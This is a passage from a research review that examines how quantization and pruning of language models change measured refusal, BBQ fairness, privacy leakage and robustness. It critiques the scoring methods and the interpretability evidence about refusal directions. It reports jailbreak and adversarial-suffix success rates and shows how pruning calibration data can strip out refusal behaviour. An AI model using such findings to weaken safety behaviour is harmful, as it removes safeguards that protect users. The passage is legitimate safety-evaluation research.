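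| Wanda, two of every four | 59.5 | 37.3 | 83.8 | 49.5 |

For Llama, a single process can explain the changes in both refusal and BBQ score. On a state-trace plot of refusal against BBQ score, the original and the four pruned copies lie on one rising curve, since in any pair, the one that refuses less also has the lower BBQ score. Quantization lowers BBQ by up to 22 points without reducing refusal, which is a single dissociation. If BBQ requires more of a shared resource than refusal does, the quantized copies fit the same curve, on the part where BBQ has started to fall but refusal has not.

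In Qwen, by contrast, SmoothQuant lowered the BBQ score by 10.6 points but the refusal score by only 1.4. SparseGPT, when free to remove any half of the weights, lowered refusal by 9 points but BBQ by only 1.8. The SmoothQuant copy is therefore better at refusing, and the SparseGPT copy is better at BBQ. This is a double dissociation in one starting model, and also a reversed association, because the stricter form of SparseGPT lowered both scores. The differences are too large to be sampling error in the tests. BBQ has over 58,000 items, and if the refusal score rests on about 700 prompts, as the list of test sets suggests, the 7.7-point gap in refusal between the two copies is about four standard errors.

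These results don't yet show that refusal and fairness have separate mechanisms in Qwen. There is only one compressed copy per method, and the results of Hong and colleagues suggest that new calibration data could shift either score by several points. This pair is also the most striking of the 21 that the seven copies form, so chance may have exaggerated the contrast. Only half of the pattern recurs in Llama, where SmoothQuant again harmed BBQ and spared refusal, but SparseGPT badly damaged both. The comparison is worth repeating with several calibration samples, and with BBQ's two kinds of question scored separately in case only the model's caution has changed.

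There is an even larger double dissociation within refusal. GPTQ reduced Llama's resistance to jailbreaks from 87% to 37% but left its refusal of plain harmful requests intact. Wanda, which removed two of every four weights, left jailbreak resistance at 91% but reduced plain refusal to 60%. But many jailbreaks work by giving the model elaborate instructions, and a badly damaged model may resist them only because it can't follow them. That would be the same effect that reduced disclosure in the low-rank models after examples of leaking. A few numbers may also be in the wrong cells of the table of safety results from von Rad and colleagues. The value 77.85 appears there three times, for two tests and both models, and several other values recur in the same way, including the 81.94 for Qwen's refusals under SparseGPT.

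Nearly the same lesion can appear to help or harm fairness, depending on the test. Lin and colleagues and von Rad and colleagues both used Wanda to remove two of every four weights from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In Lin and colleagues' study, fairness and robustness moved in opposite directions, with fairness rising from 36 to 72 and robustness falling from 72 to 47. In von Rad and colleagues' study, accuracy on the fairness test BBQ fell from 79% to 37%, little better than guessing among three answers. The studies used different calibration data, but that is unlikely to explain opposite results for fairness. They also used different fairness tests. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that some pruned models score well on one kind of fairness test because they no longer follow an instruction to choose between social groups, and Lin and colleagues' fairness score includes a test of such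 preferences.

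## Does each test score measure a single capacity?

Two fairness tests could give conflicting results for nearly the same lesion because a test score never depends only on the capacity it is named after. A score can improve because the model has become worse at something else, or stay flat because two changes cancel out. Comparing scores could therefore show a dissociation between two tests when the capacities themselves have not dissociated, so it matters how each score works.

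### Robustness can rise as accuracy falls

The usual robustness score is the accuracy a model loses when someone alters the input. Suppose a full-precision model and a compressed copy get these results:

| | Original sentences | Altered sentences | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Compressed copy | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

The copy is twice as robust by this score, although it does worse on both kinds of sentence. On a task with two possible answers, a copy that guesses gets about 50% right with or without the alterations, so it scores as perfectly robust. That probably explains why the compressed Qwen model lost almost no accuracy on question pairs in the tests by Asante and colleagues.

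Ratios don't solve the problem, because subtracting the accuracy of pure guessing can change which model looks more robust. Without the subtraction, the copy still looks better, since it keeps 40/60, or 67%, of its accuracy under attack and the full-precision model keeps 50/90, or 56%. With three possible answers, guessing gets 33.3%. After subtracting that, the full-precision model falls from 56.7 points above chance to 16.7 and keeps 29% of its advantage, while the copy falls from 26.7 to 6.7 and keeps 25%.

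Other scores that measure a difference have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues compressed three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 methods and measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On one set of factual questions, the error fell in 100 of 105 compressed copies. But some of the largest improvements were in copies whose accuracy and confidence had both fallen to nearly zero.

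### Fairness gaps and lost caution

A model that predicts that nobody earns more than $50,000 has a demographic parity gap of zero, because it gives men and women the same prediction. Its equalized odds gap is also zero, because it makes no positive predictions, right or wrong, for either group. Partial damage can also shrink the demographic parity gap. The model in the earlier example predicts a high income for 30% of men and 12% of women. If compression replaces half of its answers with coin flips, those figures become 40% and 31%, and the gap falls from 18 points to 9.

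A broken model can look fairer on income predictions but more prejudiced on BBQ. When the story doesn't settle a BBQ question, a model that guesses at random among the three options picks the stereotyped person a third of the time. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* reports that randomly pruned models gave stereotyped answers to about 33% of such questions, compared with 6.5% for the intact Gemma model.

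Milder damage is harder to interpret. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 of these unanswerable BBQ questions, five times at each of five levels of precision. They called a question unbiased if the full-precision model never chose the stereotyped person in its five runs. At 3 bits, Qwen-2.5 gave stereotyped answers to 6.0% of its unbiased questions, Mistral to 17.7% and Phi-3.5 to 21.1%.

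These changes were not just random variation between runs, although counting a question as changed after a single stereotyped answer in five runs could exaggerate the effect. At 8 bits, fewer than 1% of the unbiased questions changed. In the 3-bit Phi model, stereotyped answers made up 19.5% of all answers to the formerly unbiased questions. Since only 21.1% of those questions had changed, the changed questions must have drawn a stereotyped answer about nine times in ten.

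It is less clear that the models became more prejudiced. This table gives the average answers of the three models, with the last column worked out by subtraction:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped person | Other person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.4% | 17.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 bits | 63.1% | 24.2% | 12.7% |

"Unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, or 17.4% of their original level. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantization weakens a model's ability to withhold judgment, and that the model relies instead on stereotypes from its training text. The averages support the first claim, but the lost "unknown" answers split almost equally between the two people, with 6.7 points going to the stereotyped person and 6.6 to the other. When the models named someone, they chose the stereotyped person 74% of the time at full precision and 66% at 3 bits. One of the three models may have behaved differently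 from the average, and the figures leave out any replies that the scoring program could not read.

Heavy pruning has a similar effect. When *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* used Wanda to remove 70% of Gemma's weights, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 6.5% to 33.2%. "Unknown" answers fell to 33.7%, which leaves 33.1% for the other person. Guessing at random among the three options would produce almost the same split.

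In that study's most worrying result, removing half of Mistral's weights with Wanda raised perplexity by only 3.5% but raised stereotyped answers from 28% to 52%, far more than guessing can explain. This could still happen without a stronger stereotype if the model answered "unknown" less often. When the intact Mistral named anyone, it chose the stereotyped person 71% of the time. If that rate stayed the same and "unknown" answers fell from 60.5% to 27%, stereotyped answers would reach 52%.

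Wu and colleagues removed the effect of caution from their BBQ scores by ignoring the "unknown" option and checking only which of the two people the model preferred. By this measure, compression changed the overall preference for the stereotyped person by between −5 and +4 points, and mostly reduced it. Their models and methods differ from those of Rath and Maliakkal, but both results are consistent with compression mainly making models less cautious.

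An overall score can also barely change while its parts shift in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues tested this with WinoBias, a set of sentences that link a pronoun to an occupation. After 3-bit quantization with a method called OmniQuant, Llama's bias toward the stereotype rose by about 6 points on male items and fell by about 4 on female ones, so the overall score hardly moved. After ShortGPT removed 15% of the model's layers, the bias rose by about 7 points on male items and fell by about 9 on female ones.

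If compression had simply made "he" more likely everywhere, it would have produced the same rise on male items and fall on female ones, because "he" is the stereotyped choice for a sheriff and the unstereotyped choice for a nurse. Neither the flat average nor the two shifts would then be good evidence of how strong the model's stereotypes are.

Smaller groups of items show larger changes, but the evidence for them is weaker. Pruning two of every four weights with SparseGPT reduced Llama's preference for the stereotype by 53 points on female items about secretaries, while the overall score fell by 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change on the secretary items runs from −78 to −14. That change was also the largest of many, so the true effect is probably smaller.

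### Sensitivity and threshold in refusal

A model could refuse fewer harmful requests because it no longer recognises them or because it has become less ready to refuse anything. To tell these apart, one needs harmless requests as well, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

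Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the two explanations. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusal, each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses if the amount is high enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful requests and from harmless ones, in standard deviations. The threshold c is measured from the midpoint between those averages, so a positive c means that the model is reluctant to refuse. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

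d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here are two invented copies of one model, each of which refuses 60% of harmful requests:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-precision model | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
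| Copy A | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |
| Copy B | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Suppose we have two compressed copies of a model. Copy A distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the original did but rarely refuses, while copy B has lost most of its ability to distinguish them. A test that uses only harmful requests gives both copies the same score, so the refusal losses that Kadadekar measured on AdvBench could reflect either change. The Llama copy that von Rad and colleagues pruned with Wanda looks more like copy A, since it refused fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

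Thresholds can shift substantially without any damage to the model. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes for a model. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in threshold, but only 8% of that in sensitivity. All 13 models had a lower threshold when the prompt stressed refusing (0.30 on average) than when it stressed answering (0.55). For a model with a sensitivity of 2.4, that difference would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82%, and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%.

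If a sentence of instructions can shift the threshold without impairing the model's ability to recognise harm, compression might do the same. The evidence is strongest for the ten open-weight models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the other three on only about 30 requests each.

### What happened when researchers compressed the attention cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) has the fullest data on both kinds of error. As a model writes, it keeps a cache of numbers about every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. Xu and colleagues quantized this cache in 11 models and left the weights unchanged. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe.

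With a 2-bit cache, the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 model refused 85.2% of the harmless requests, up from 2.0%. It also complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, rather than a shift in the model's refusal threshold. A threshold shift would have moved both refusal rates in the same direction.

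But the loss is suspiciously large. The original model refused 76.5% of the unsafe requests. If 54.9% of those refusals disappeared, 34.5% of the unsafe requests were still refused, plus at most the 23.5% that the model had originally answered. The hit rate was therefore between 34.5% and 58%, well below the false-alarm rate. The table gives the resulting sensitivity and threshold, along with those of a larger model, Mistral-Small, under milder compression:

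| | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B, full precision | 76.5% | 2.0% | 2.78 | 0.67 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 2-bit cache | 34.5% to 58.0% | 85.2% | −1.44 to −0.84 | −0.62 to −0.32 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, full precision | 91.5% | 12.0% | 2.55 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 3-bit cache | 89.5% to 98.0% | 22.4% | 2.01 to 2.81 | −0.65 to −0.25 |

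A model that could no longer tell the two kinds of request apart would have a sensitivity of about zero. Yi's is clearly negative, so something else must have happened, most likely in the labelling. Xu and colleagues labelled replies with a classifier that they checked against human labels, and they told the human labellers to count garbled text as refusal. Yi's perplexity had risen from 5.3 to 225, so much of what it wrote was probably garbled, which may account for many of its "false refusals".

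Mistral-Small is more informative because its perplexity rose only from 10.0 to 12.0. Its false refusals nearly doubled, a change of about three standard errors, but it still refused all but 2.2% of the unsafe requests it had refused before. Its refusal threshold clearly fell, while its sensitivity may not have changed. The same compression raised its refusals on HarmBench, a list of harmful requests, from 63.4% to 78.1%, which would look like a safety improvement to anyone who saw only that score.

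Xu and colleagues also found that refusal totals can stay steady while many individual decisions change. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral refused 63.1% of AdvBench requests at full precision and 63.5% with a 3-bit cache. But 17.1% of its original refusals had turned into compliance, so a similar number of requests must have changed from compliance to refusal. One would expect this if quantization adds noise to decisions that were close to the threshold.

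The way researchers detect refusals can also add errors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a search for standard refusal phrases with a judgment of what each reply did. The search put the refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 32.8%, but the judged rate was 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Anthropic's Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search found too few refusals, 7.0% instead of 11.5%. Compressed models may be prone to the second error, because Kadadekar found that the copies that lost the most refusals also varied their opening phrases the most. A phrase search could count some refusals with new wording as compliance.

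### Forgetting and declining

A model can keep an email address private because it doesn't remember it or because it declines to reveal it. If the model declines equally often whether or not it remembers the address, then

leak rate = share of addresses remembered × share of requests not declined

Suppose a full-precision chat model remembers 10% of the addresses and declines 60% of requests for them. It leaks 10% × 40%, or 4%, of the addresses. A compressed copy remembers 2% and declines only 10% of requests, so it leaks 2% × 90%, or 1.8%. If the privacy score rewards lower leakage, the compressed copy scores better even though it rarely declines a request.

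When the address is in the prompt, the same two models don't have to recall it, and their rate of disclosure would rise from 40% to 90%. The two kinds of leakage that Asante and colleagues measured could therefore move in opposite directions without any mechanism specific to privacy.

Some privacy tests measure refusal. Xu and colleagues report a "privacy leak" rate based on 21 requests, such as one for John Smith's social security number. The rate is the share of previously refused requests that the model then complied with, whether or not it revealed real private information, so a reply with an invented number could count as a leak.

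From these requests, Xu and colleagues infer that privacy is more fragile than refusal in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5. With a 4-bit cache, three of the model's 17 privacy refusals flipped (17.6%), compared with one of its 19 refusals of other harmful requests (5.3%). With a 3-bit cache, none of the privacy refusals flipped and two of the others did. These counts are far too small to show a dissociation, and both scores measure refusal anyway.

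### Scores that would isolate each capacity better

To compare robustness, it helps to use only the sentences that both models get right before the alterations. Suppose the earlier model that scores 90% and 50% was tested on 100 sentences. At full precision, it gets 60 easy sentences and 30 hard ones right, and after the alterations it still gets 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones. The compressed copy gets only the 60 easy ones right, and after the alterations it still gets 40 of them. On the sentences that both models could do, the full-precision model keeps 75% and the copy keeps 67%. The copy is slightly less robust, and it looked better only because it had already failed the hard sentences. This method leaves few sentences to compare when the copy is badly damaged.

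The other capacities need more than one number each:

| Capacity | Scores to report separately |
|---|---|
| Fairness | How often the model names anyone when the answer is unknown; how often it then names the stereotyped person; its accuracy when the story gives the answer |
| Refusal | Sensitivity and threshold, from harmful and harmless requests on similar subjects |
| Privacy of memorised data | How much more probable the model finds a real address than an invented one; how often it declines to give addresses that it remembers |
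| Privacy of data in the prompt | How often it discloses private details; how often it gives harmless details from the same prompt |

The probability a model assigns to a real address shows what it remembers without giving it a chance to decline. Harmless details in the prompt also help distinguish withholding information from losing track of it. A copy that can repeat someone's favourite film but withholds their phone number is protecting the number, while one that can repeat neither has probably lost track of the prompt. In all these tests, garbled replies should be counted separately because they are neither refusals nor answers.

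Fairness scores for men, women and other groups should also stay separate and keep their signs, so that opposite shifts can't cancel. The separate scores are less precise, because the intact Gemma names someone in only about 7% of the unanswerable questions, or roughly 860 of the 12,148, which leaves few answers for each group.

With separate scores, we can also test whether a general readiness to hold back drives both refusals and "unknown" answers. If it does, the refusal threshold and the rate of "unknown" answers should shift together across many kinds of compression, even when sensitivity to harm and the preference for stereotypes do not. A plot of refusal rate against BBQ accuracy could miss this, because each of those scores mixes the readiness to hold back with something else.

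## Does compression damage particular mechanisms or everything a little?

Compression appears to damage the whole model a little and some mechanisms more than others. Rounding or pruning adds error throughout a model, and that error distorts weak internal signals more than strong ones. But two methods that store a model in about the same number of bits can have quite different effects on a behaviour such as refusal. The evidence for both claims is limited because researchers have mostly looked inside small compressed models.

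### Features before and after rounding

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern, so they are easier to interpret than single neurons.

Duan, in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, took an autoencoder made for the full-precision model and kept it fixed as a measuring instrument. Duan ran the same text through the original and through a compressed copy, recorded how strongly each feature fired at every token, and calculated the correlation between the two records. A feature survived if its correlation was above 0.9 and counted as damaged if it was below 0.5. The table calls the features in between "blurred". It shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter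 model:

| Compression | Change in perplexity | Survived | Blurred | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |
| Smallest 16% of weights pruned | +6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

At 6 bits, half of the features no longer closely matched their originals, although the model predicted text nearly as well as before. At 7 bits, it predicted text slightly better, even though almost a fifth of the features no longer closely matched their originals.

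A second, much smaller model, Pythia-70M, declined in a similar way, with large differences between layers. At 6 bits, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 but 62.4% survived at layer 4, probably because errors build up from layer to layer. If refusal depended on late layers and fairness on early ones, this effect alone could make refusal look more fragile.

Duan could predict which features would survive from four simple statistics of the full-precision model. In Gemma, the prediction ranked a surviving feature above a failed one 97% of the time. The best single predictor was a feature's peak activation. At 6 bits, 5% of the quarter of Gemma's features with the weakest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the strongest.

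This is what one would expect if compression added about the same amount of noise to every feature. Suppose that a feature normally varies with standard deviation s, and compression adds an independent error with standard deviation e. Then

correlation = s / √(s² + e²)

With e = 1, a strong feature (s = 4) has a correlation of 0.97 and survives, while a weak one (s = 1) has a correlation of 0.71 and doesn't. This is true regardless of what the two features represent.

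### One lesion given twice

For comparison, the last row of the table shows a pruned copy. Duan pruned it to roughly match the 6-bit copy's perplexity, then ranked the features by how much each method had harmed them. The two rankings correlated at 0.98 in both models. The reported overlap implies that practically every Gemma feature that failed under quantization also failed under pruning. If failures under the two methods were independent, only about 61% would have.

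So two compression methods may do the same damage. This is a serious problem for the proposal, which needs lesions that damage different things. It also means that a capacity whose features fire weakly could fail first under both methods, whatever its mechanism. This would be another case of the resource artefact, with signal strength as the resource.

The choice of methods may partly explain the near-perfect agreement. Simple rounding is a mild form of pruning, since it sets any weight within half a grid step of zero to zero (as with −0.04 in the worked row at the start). Duan also did not test whether adding random noise to the weights produces the same ranking, as it might if survival depends mainly on signal strength.

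There are other reasons to be cautious about generalising from Duan's results. Duan compared the two methods only under mild compression, whereas pruning in practice often removes half the weights. Neither method used calibration data. The original Gemma also had perplexities of 459 and 46 on two measures, which seem high for a capable model and may mean it wasn't running normally.

For the alignment capacities, the choice of text may matter most. Duan used Wikipedia articles and counted only features that fired on more than one token in a thousand, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384 features. A feature that responds to requests for help with a crime would probably have fired too rarely to be counted.

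The evidence so far suggests that rare features survive pruning better than frequent ones. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. When they removed the smallest 30% of weights from Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. They suggest that frequent features share weights with many other features, which makes it harder to prune the model without damaging them.

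Their method makes this contrast hard to trust. They trained a new autoencoder on each pruned model and looked for matching features. Two autoencoders trained on the *same* model from different random starting points shared only 1 to 4% of their features, but the comparisons of original and pruned models seem to have used the same starting point for both. Rare features get little training, so some may match only because they barely moved from that starting point. Duan's fixed autoencoder avoids this problem, and frequent features failed more often with it too, so the tendency is probably real, though the measured size of the difference may be wrong.

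Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survive compression matter more. They deleted features one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The effect differed by at most 1.2% between the best-preserved and worst-preserved features. This is weak evidence that survival is unrelated to importance, because each test replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which missed more than a third of their variation. That error probably hid the effect of deleting any one feature.

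Wanda, a pruning method that takes activations into account, preserved up to 3.7 times as many features as removing the smallest weights did. In the model with the largest gap, most of the difference could be due to how severely each method damaged the model, since Wanda also raised perplexity far less. But severity alone can't explain the result in Gemma 3, where Wanda preserved more features (67% against 52%) even though it raised perplexity from 64 to 822, compared with 333 for removing the smallest weights.

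### Errors that push

Correlation also misses damage that scales down a feature's activations. If the activations on three prompts fall from 0, 2 and 4 to 0, 1 and 2, the old and new values are still perfectly correlated, but a model that refuses whenever the feature exceeds 3 would stop refusing the third prompt. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) simulates a related failure, in which a uniform shift in a detector's scores preserved their ranking but reduced accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%.

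Compression might therefore blur the same features whatever the method, yet push the model towards or away from refusal depending on the exact errors it introduces. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested this with unusually good controls. Two small chat models changed in opposite directions after plain 4-bit rounding. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.

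Kaya then added other errors of the same size to the original weights. Some were the real rounding errors with their signs reversed, and others were random. The table also includes AWQ and Q4_K_M, one of the 4-bit GGUF formats:

| Change to the weights | Qwen: harmful continuations | Llama: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
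| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Random errors of the same size as the rounding errors had almost no effect on refusal on average, so fragility alone doesn't explain the harm from rounding. Reversing the rounding errors reversed the estimated shift, and halving them in Llama still lowered compliance by 5.8 points, although the model's predictions on harmless text had barely changed. The effect on refusal therefore depends on the pattern of errors, and two compression methods with similar numbers of bits can affect refusal differently.

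The Llama result is less clear than the averages make it look. The effects of the six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three that shuffled the real errors averaged about half the real effect. Six draws give only a rough estimate of the effect of random damage.

This shows that different compression methods need not cause the same damage, which makes compression more useful as a lesion. But the shift in a copy's behavior comes from the accidental pattern of its rounding errors. If one copy loses refusal and another loses fairness, the cause may be chance differences in rounding, much like the lucky and unlucky lesions in Juola and Plunkett's network.

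### Does the refusal direction move?

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili compared compression methods by tracking the refusal direction in Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. They averaged the activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for every layer and for several token positions. They chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when erased and caused them when added. The direction's source is the layer and token position it came from.

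Chhabra and Khalili repeated the search in each compressed copy and found that a single direction still controlled refusal in all of them. After quantization, the direction had the same source as before and a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. After pruning, the source moved in four of five copies, and the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90. They conclude that this difference is why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

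The contrast between methods is probably real, but the size of the change after pruning is doubtful. The search keeps only the best candidate, so a small change in scores can change which layer or position the direction comes from. Directions from different layers or positions may differ considerably even in an undamaged model. The similarity was 0.90 in the one pruned copy where the layer and position stayed the same, and all the lower figures come from copies where at least one of them changed.

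The high similarity after quantization needs checking too, because an estimate from a limited number of prompts is noisy. Varshney gives a formula for how closely two estimates of the same direction should agree if each uses a different half of the prompts:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind, d is the number of values in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations, in standard deviations. For a small Qwen model with n = 256, ρ = 61.3 and d = 1,536, κ is 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. Chhabra and Khalili report using 128 prompts of each kind, although Varshney argues that their published cosine of 0.996 can't count as evidence of preservation because the sample size is missing. If Llama 2 separates the two kinds of prompt about as well as Qwen does, 128 prompts of each kind imply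 an expected cosine of roughly 0.97 to 0.99. The published value is higher, so the direction probably stayed close to where it was.

A nearly unchanged refusal direction doesn't show that a quantized model still refuses. Chhabra and Khalili report no attack results for their quantized copies, and Kadadekar found similarities above 0.97 even in copies whose refusals had collapsed. In Varshney's test, the direction in a 4-bit Qwen model had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, a rotation of about 15 degrees and more than sampling noise could explain. But an activation along the old direction would still keep about 97% of its length along the new one, and the loss seems far too small to remove most of a model's refusals.

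Kaya found only weak support for the idea that compression weakens refusal by shifting activations along an unchanged refusal direction. When Kaya supplied the start of a compliant reply, the 4-bit Qwen model's activations shifted away from refusal and harmful continuations rose. But on jailbreak prompts with no such start, the activations shifted almost twice as far and behaviour did not change significantly. Across 15 altered versions of Qwen, the size of the shift had no significant relation to the change in compliance. So a model can fail to refuse even when its refusal direction is intact, and a shift along that direction does not reliably predict this failure.

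Measurements of the attention cache suggest that much of the damage to refusal comes from the total amount of error. Xu and colleagues found that 3-bit quantization caused 8.2 times as much error along the refusal direction in a Qwen model as in a Mistral model. The total error was 4.5 times as large in Qwen, so a greater concentration of error along the refusal direction explains only the remaining factor of about 1.8.

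However, the damage was uneven across the cache. The cache holds keys, which help the model decide what earlier tokens to attend to, and values, which carry the content it takes from those tokens. Quantizing only the keys produced 76% to 102% of the full damage to alignment in eight of nine models. This shows that keys are more sensitive to rounding than values in those eight models, but not whether refusal depends on keys more than other abilities do.

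### Circuits in vision-language models

Elluru, Singh and colleagues, in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, also found that pruning and quantization affect models differently. They studied two models that answer questions about images, and compressed the parts that process the image and pass it to the language model. To find the circuit (the components that an answer depends on), they took pairs of images that differ in the colour or size of an object, swapped activations between them one component at a time, and recorded how much each swap changed the answer.

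They also trained an autoencoder on the original and compressed models together, to see which features the two had in common. The ranges below cover both models:

| | Half the weights pruned with Wanda | 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the 25 most important components | 0.72 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Overlap of the 25 least important components | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Features present in both original and copy | 92% to 98% | 64% to 76% |
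| Average cosine similarity of those features | 0.10 to 0.47 | 0.69 to 0.73 |

Pruning and quantization may be different kinds of lesion. Elluru and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps the circuits but rotates and weakens the features, while quantization alters the circuits but leaves the surviving features better aligned.

The evidence that compression alters circuits is weaker than it appears. Quantization preserved the set of most important components slightly better than pruning did, although it changed their order more. The large difference is in the ranking of the least important components, which may be mostly noise and has little effect on the answers. The feature results are also uncertain, because the autoencoders had to learn at least 3,072 features from about 470 training examples, and between 24% and 86% of the features never became active.

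For refusal, the study used another model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, and 420 harmful inputs. A judge model separated genuine refusals from incoherent replies:

| Compression | Genuine refusal | Compliance | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 61.0% | 0.0% |
| Wanda, 10% of weights | 37.0% | 61.6% | 1.4% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 62.3% | 2.1% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 64.4% | 3.8% |
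| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 22.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 64.2% | 1.9% |

General damage alone could account for Elluru and colleagues' results, although they argue that pruning and quantization degrade refusal in distinct ways that reflect the internal changes. The quantized copy looks much like the copies with 20% or 30% of their weights pruned, and differences of two or three points are within the margin of error. On a state-trace plot of refusal against incoherence, all six versions would lie close to a single curve.

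The same study has some direct evidence that refusal in LLaVA is spread widely. Elluru and colleagues identified the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal and pruned half the weights in only those components. Genuine refusals fell to 32.5%, compared with 32.6% when they pruned 30 random components. Either refusal does not depend especially on the 30 components they identified, or the method for finding them was poor.

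### How calibration data steers the damage

Calibration data is usually ordinary text, which rarely calls for refusals. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute size multiplied by the typical strength of its incoming activation, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. Take two weights in the same row:

| | Weight | Activation on ordinary text | Activation on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
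| Weight A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight B | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

If the calibration data has no harmful requests, A scores 0.1 and B scores 0, so Wanda removes B first. Removing B doesn't change the output on ordinary text, but on a harmful request B would have contributed 5 to the output and A only 0.1. If one calibration token in ten came from a harmful request, B's typical activation would be √(0.1 × 10²), or 3.2, and its score would rise to 1.6, so Wanda would keep B and remove A.

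A capacity can therefore fail because the calibration text rarely exercised it, even if its mechanism is no more fragile than any other. Fairness and privacy could suffer in the same way. The loss of a capacity would then reflect gaps in the calibration text more than how the model is organised.

Chhabra and Khalili ran close to a direct test. They pruned half the weights of each chat model twice with Wanda. For one copy they used general instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out, and for the other they used harmful requests together with refusals. They then attacked the copies by adding strings of text designed to defeat refusal:

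| Calibration data | Llama 2: attacks that succeed | Llama 2: similarity of refusal direction | Llama 3: attacks that succeed | Llama 3: similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 9% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| General instructions | 24% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.90 |
| Harmful requests and refusals | 13% | 0.35 | 4% | 0.73 |

Calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage in both models. If each score rests on 100 requests, each difference between the two pruned copies is about two standard errors, so the agreement between the models is stronger evidence than either result alone. The test and calibration requests were different but both came from the AdvBench list, so the benefit might be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. With no attack, the choice of calibration data made no difference in Llama 2 and only a 3-point difference in Llama 3.

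The table also counts against Chhabra and Khalili's explanation of why pruned models are less safe. In both models, the copy whose refusal direction had changed *more* resisted attacks better.

The Llama 2 copy calibrated on refusals was better at refusing than the other copy, but it scored 1.5 to 4.5 points lower on four of five tests of general ability. If this holds up in repeated runs, refusal and general ability don't depend equally on all the same weights. This comparison is more informative than most comparisons between methods because the same method removed the same share of weights from both copies, and only the calibration data differed.

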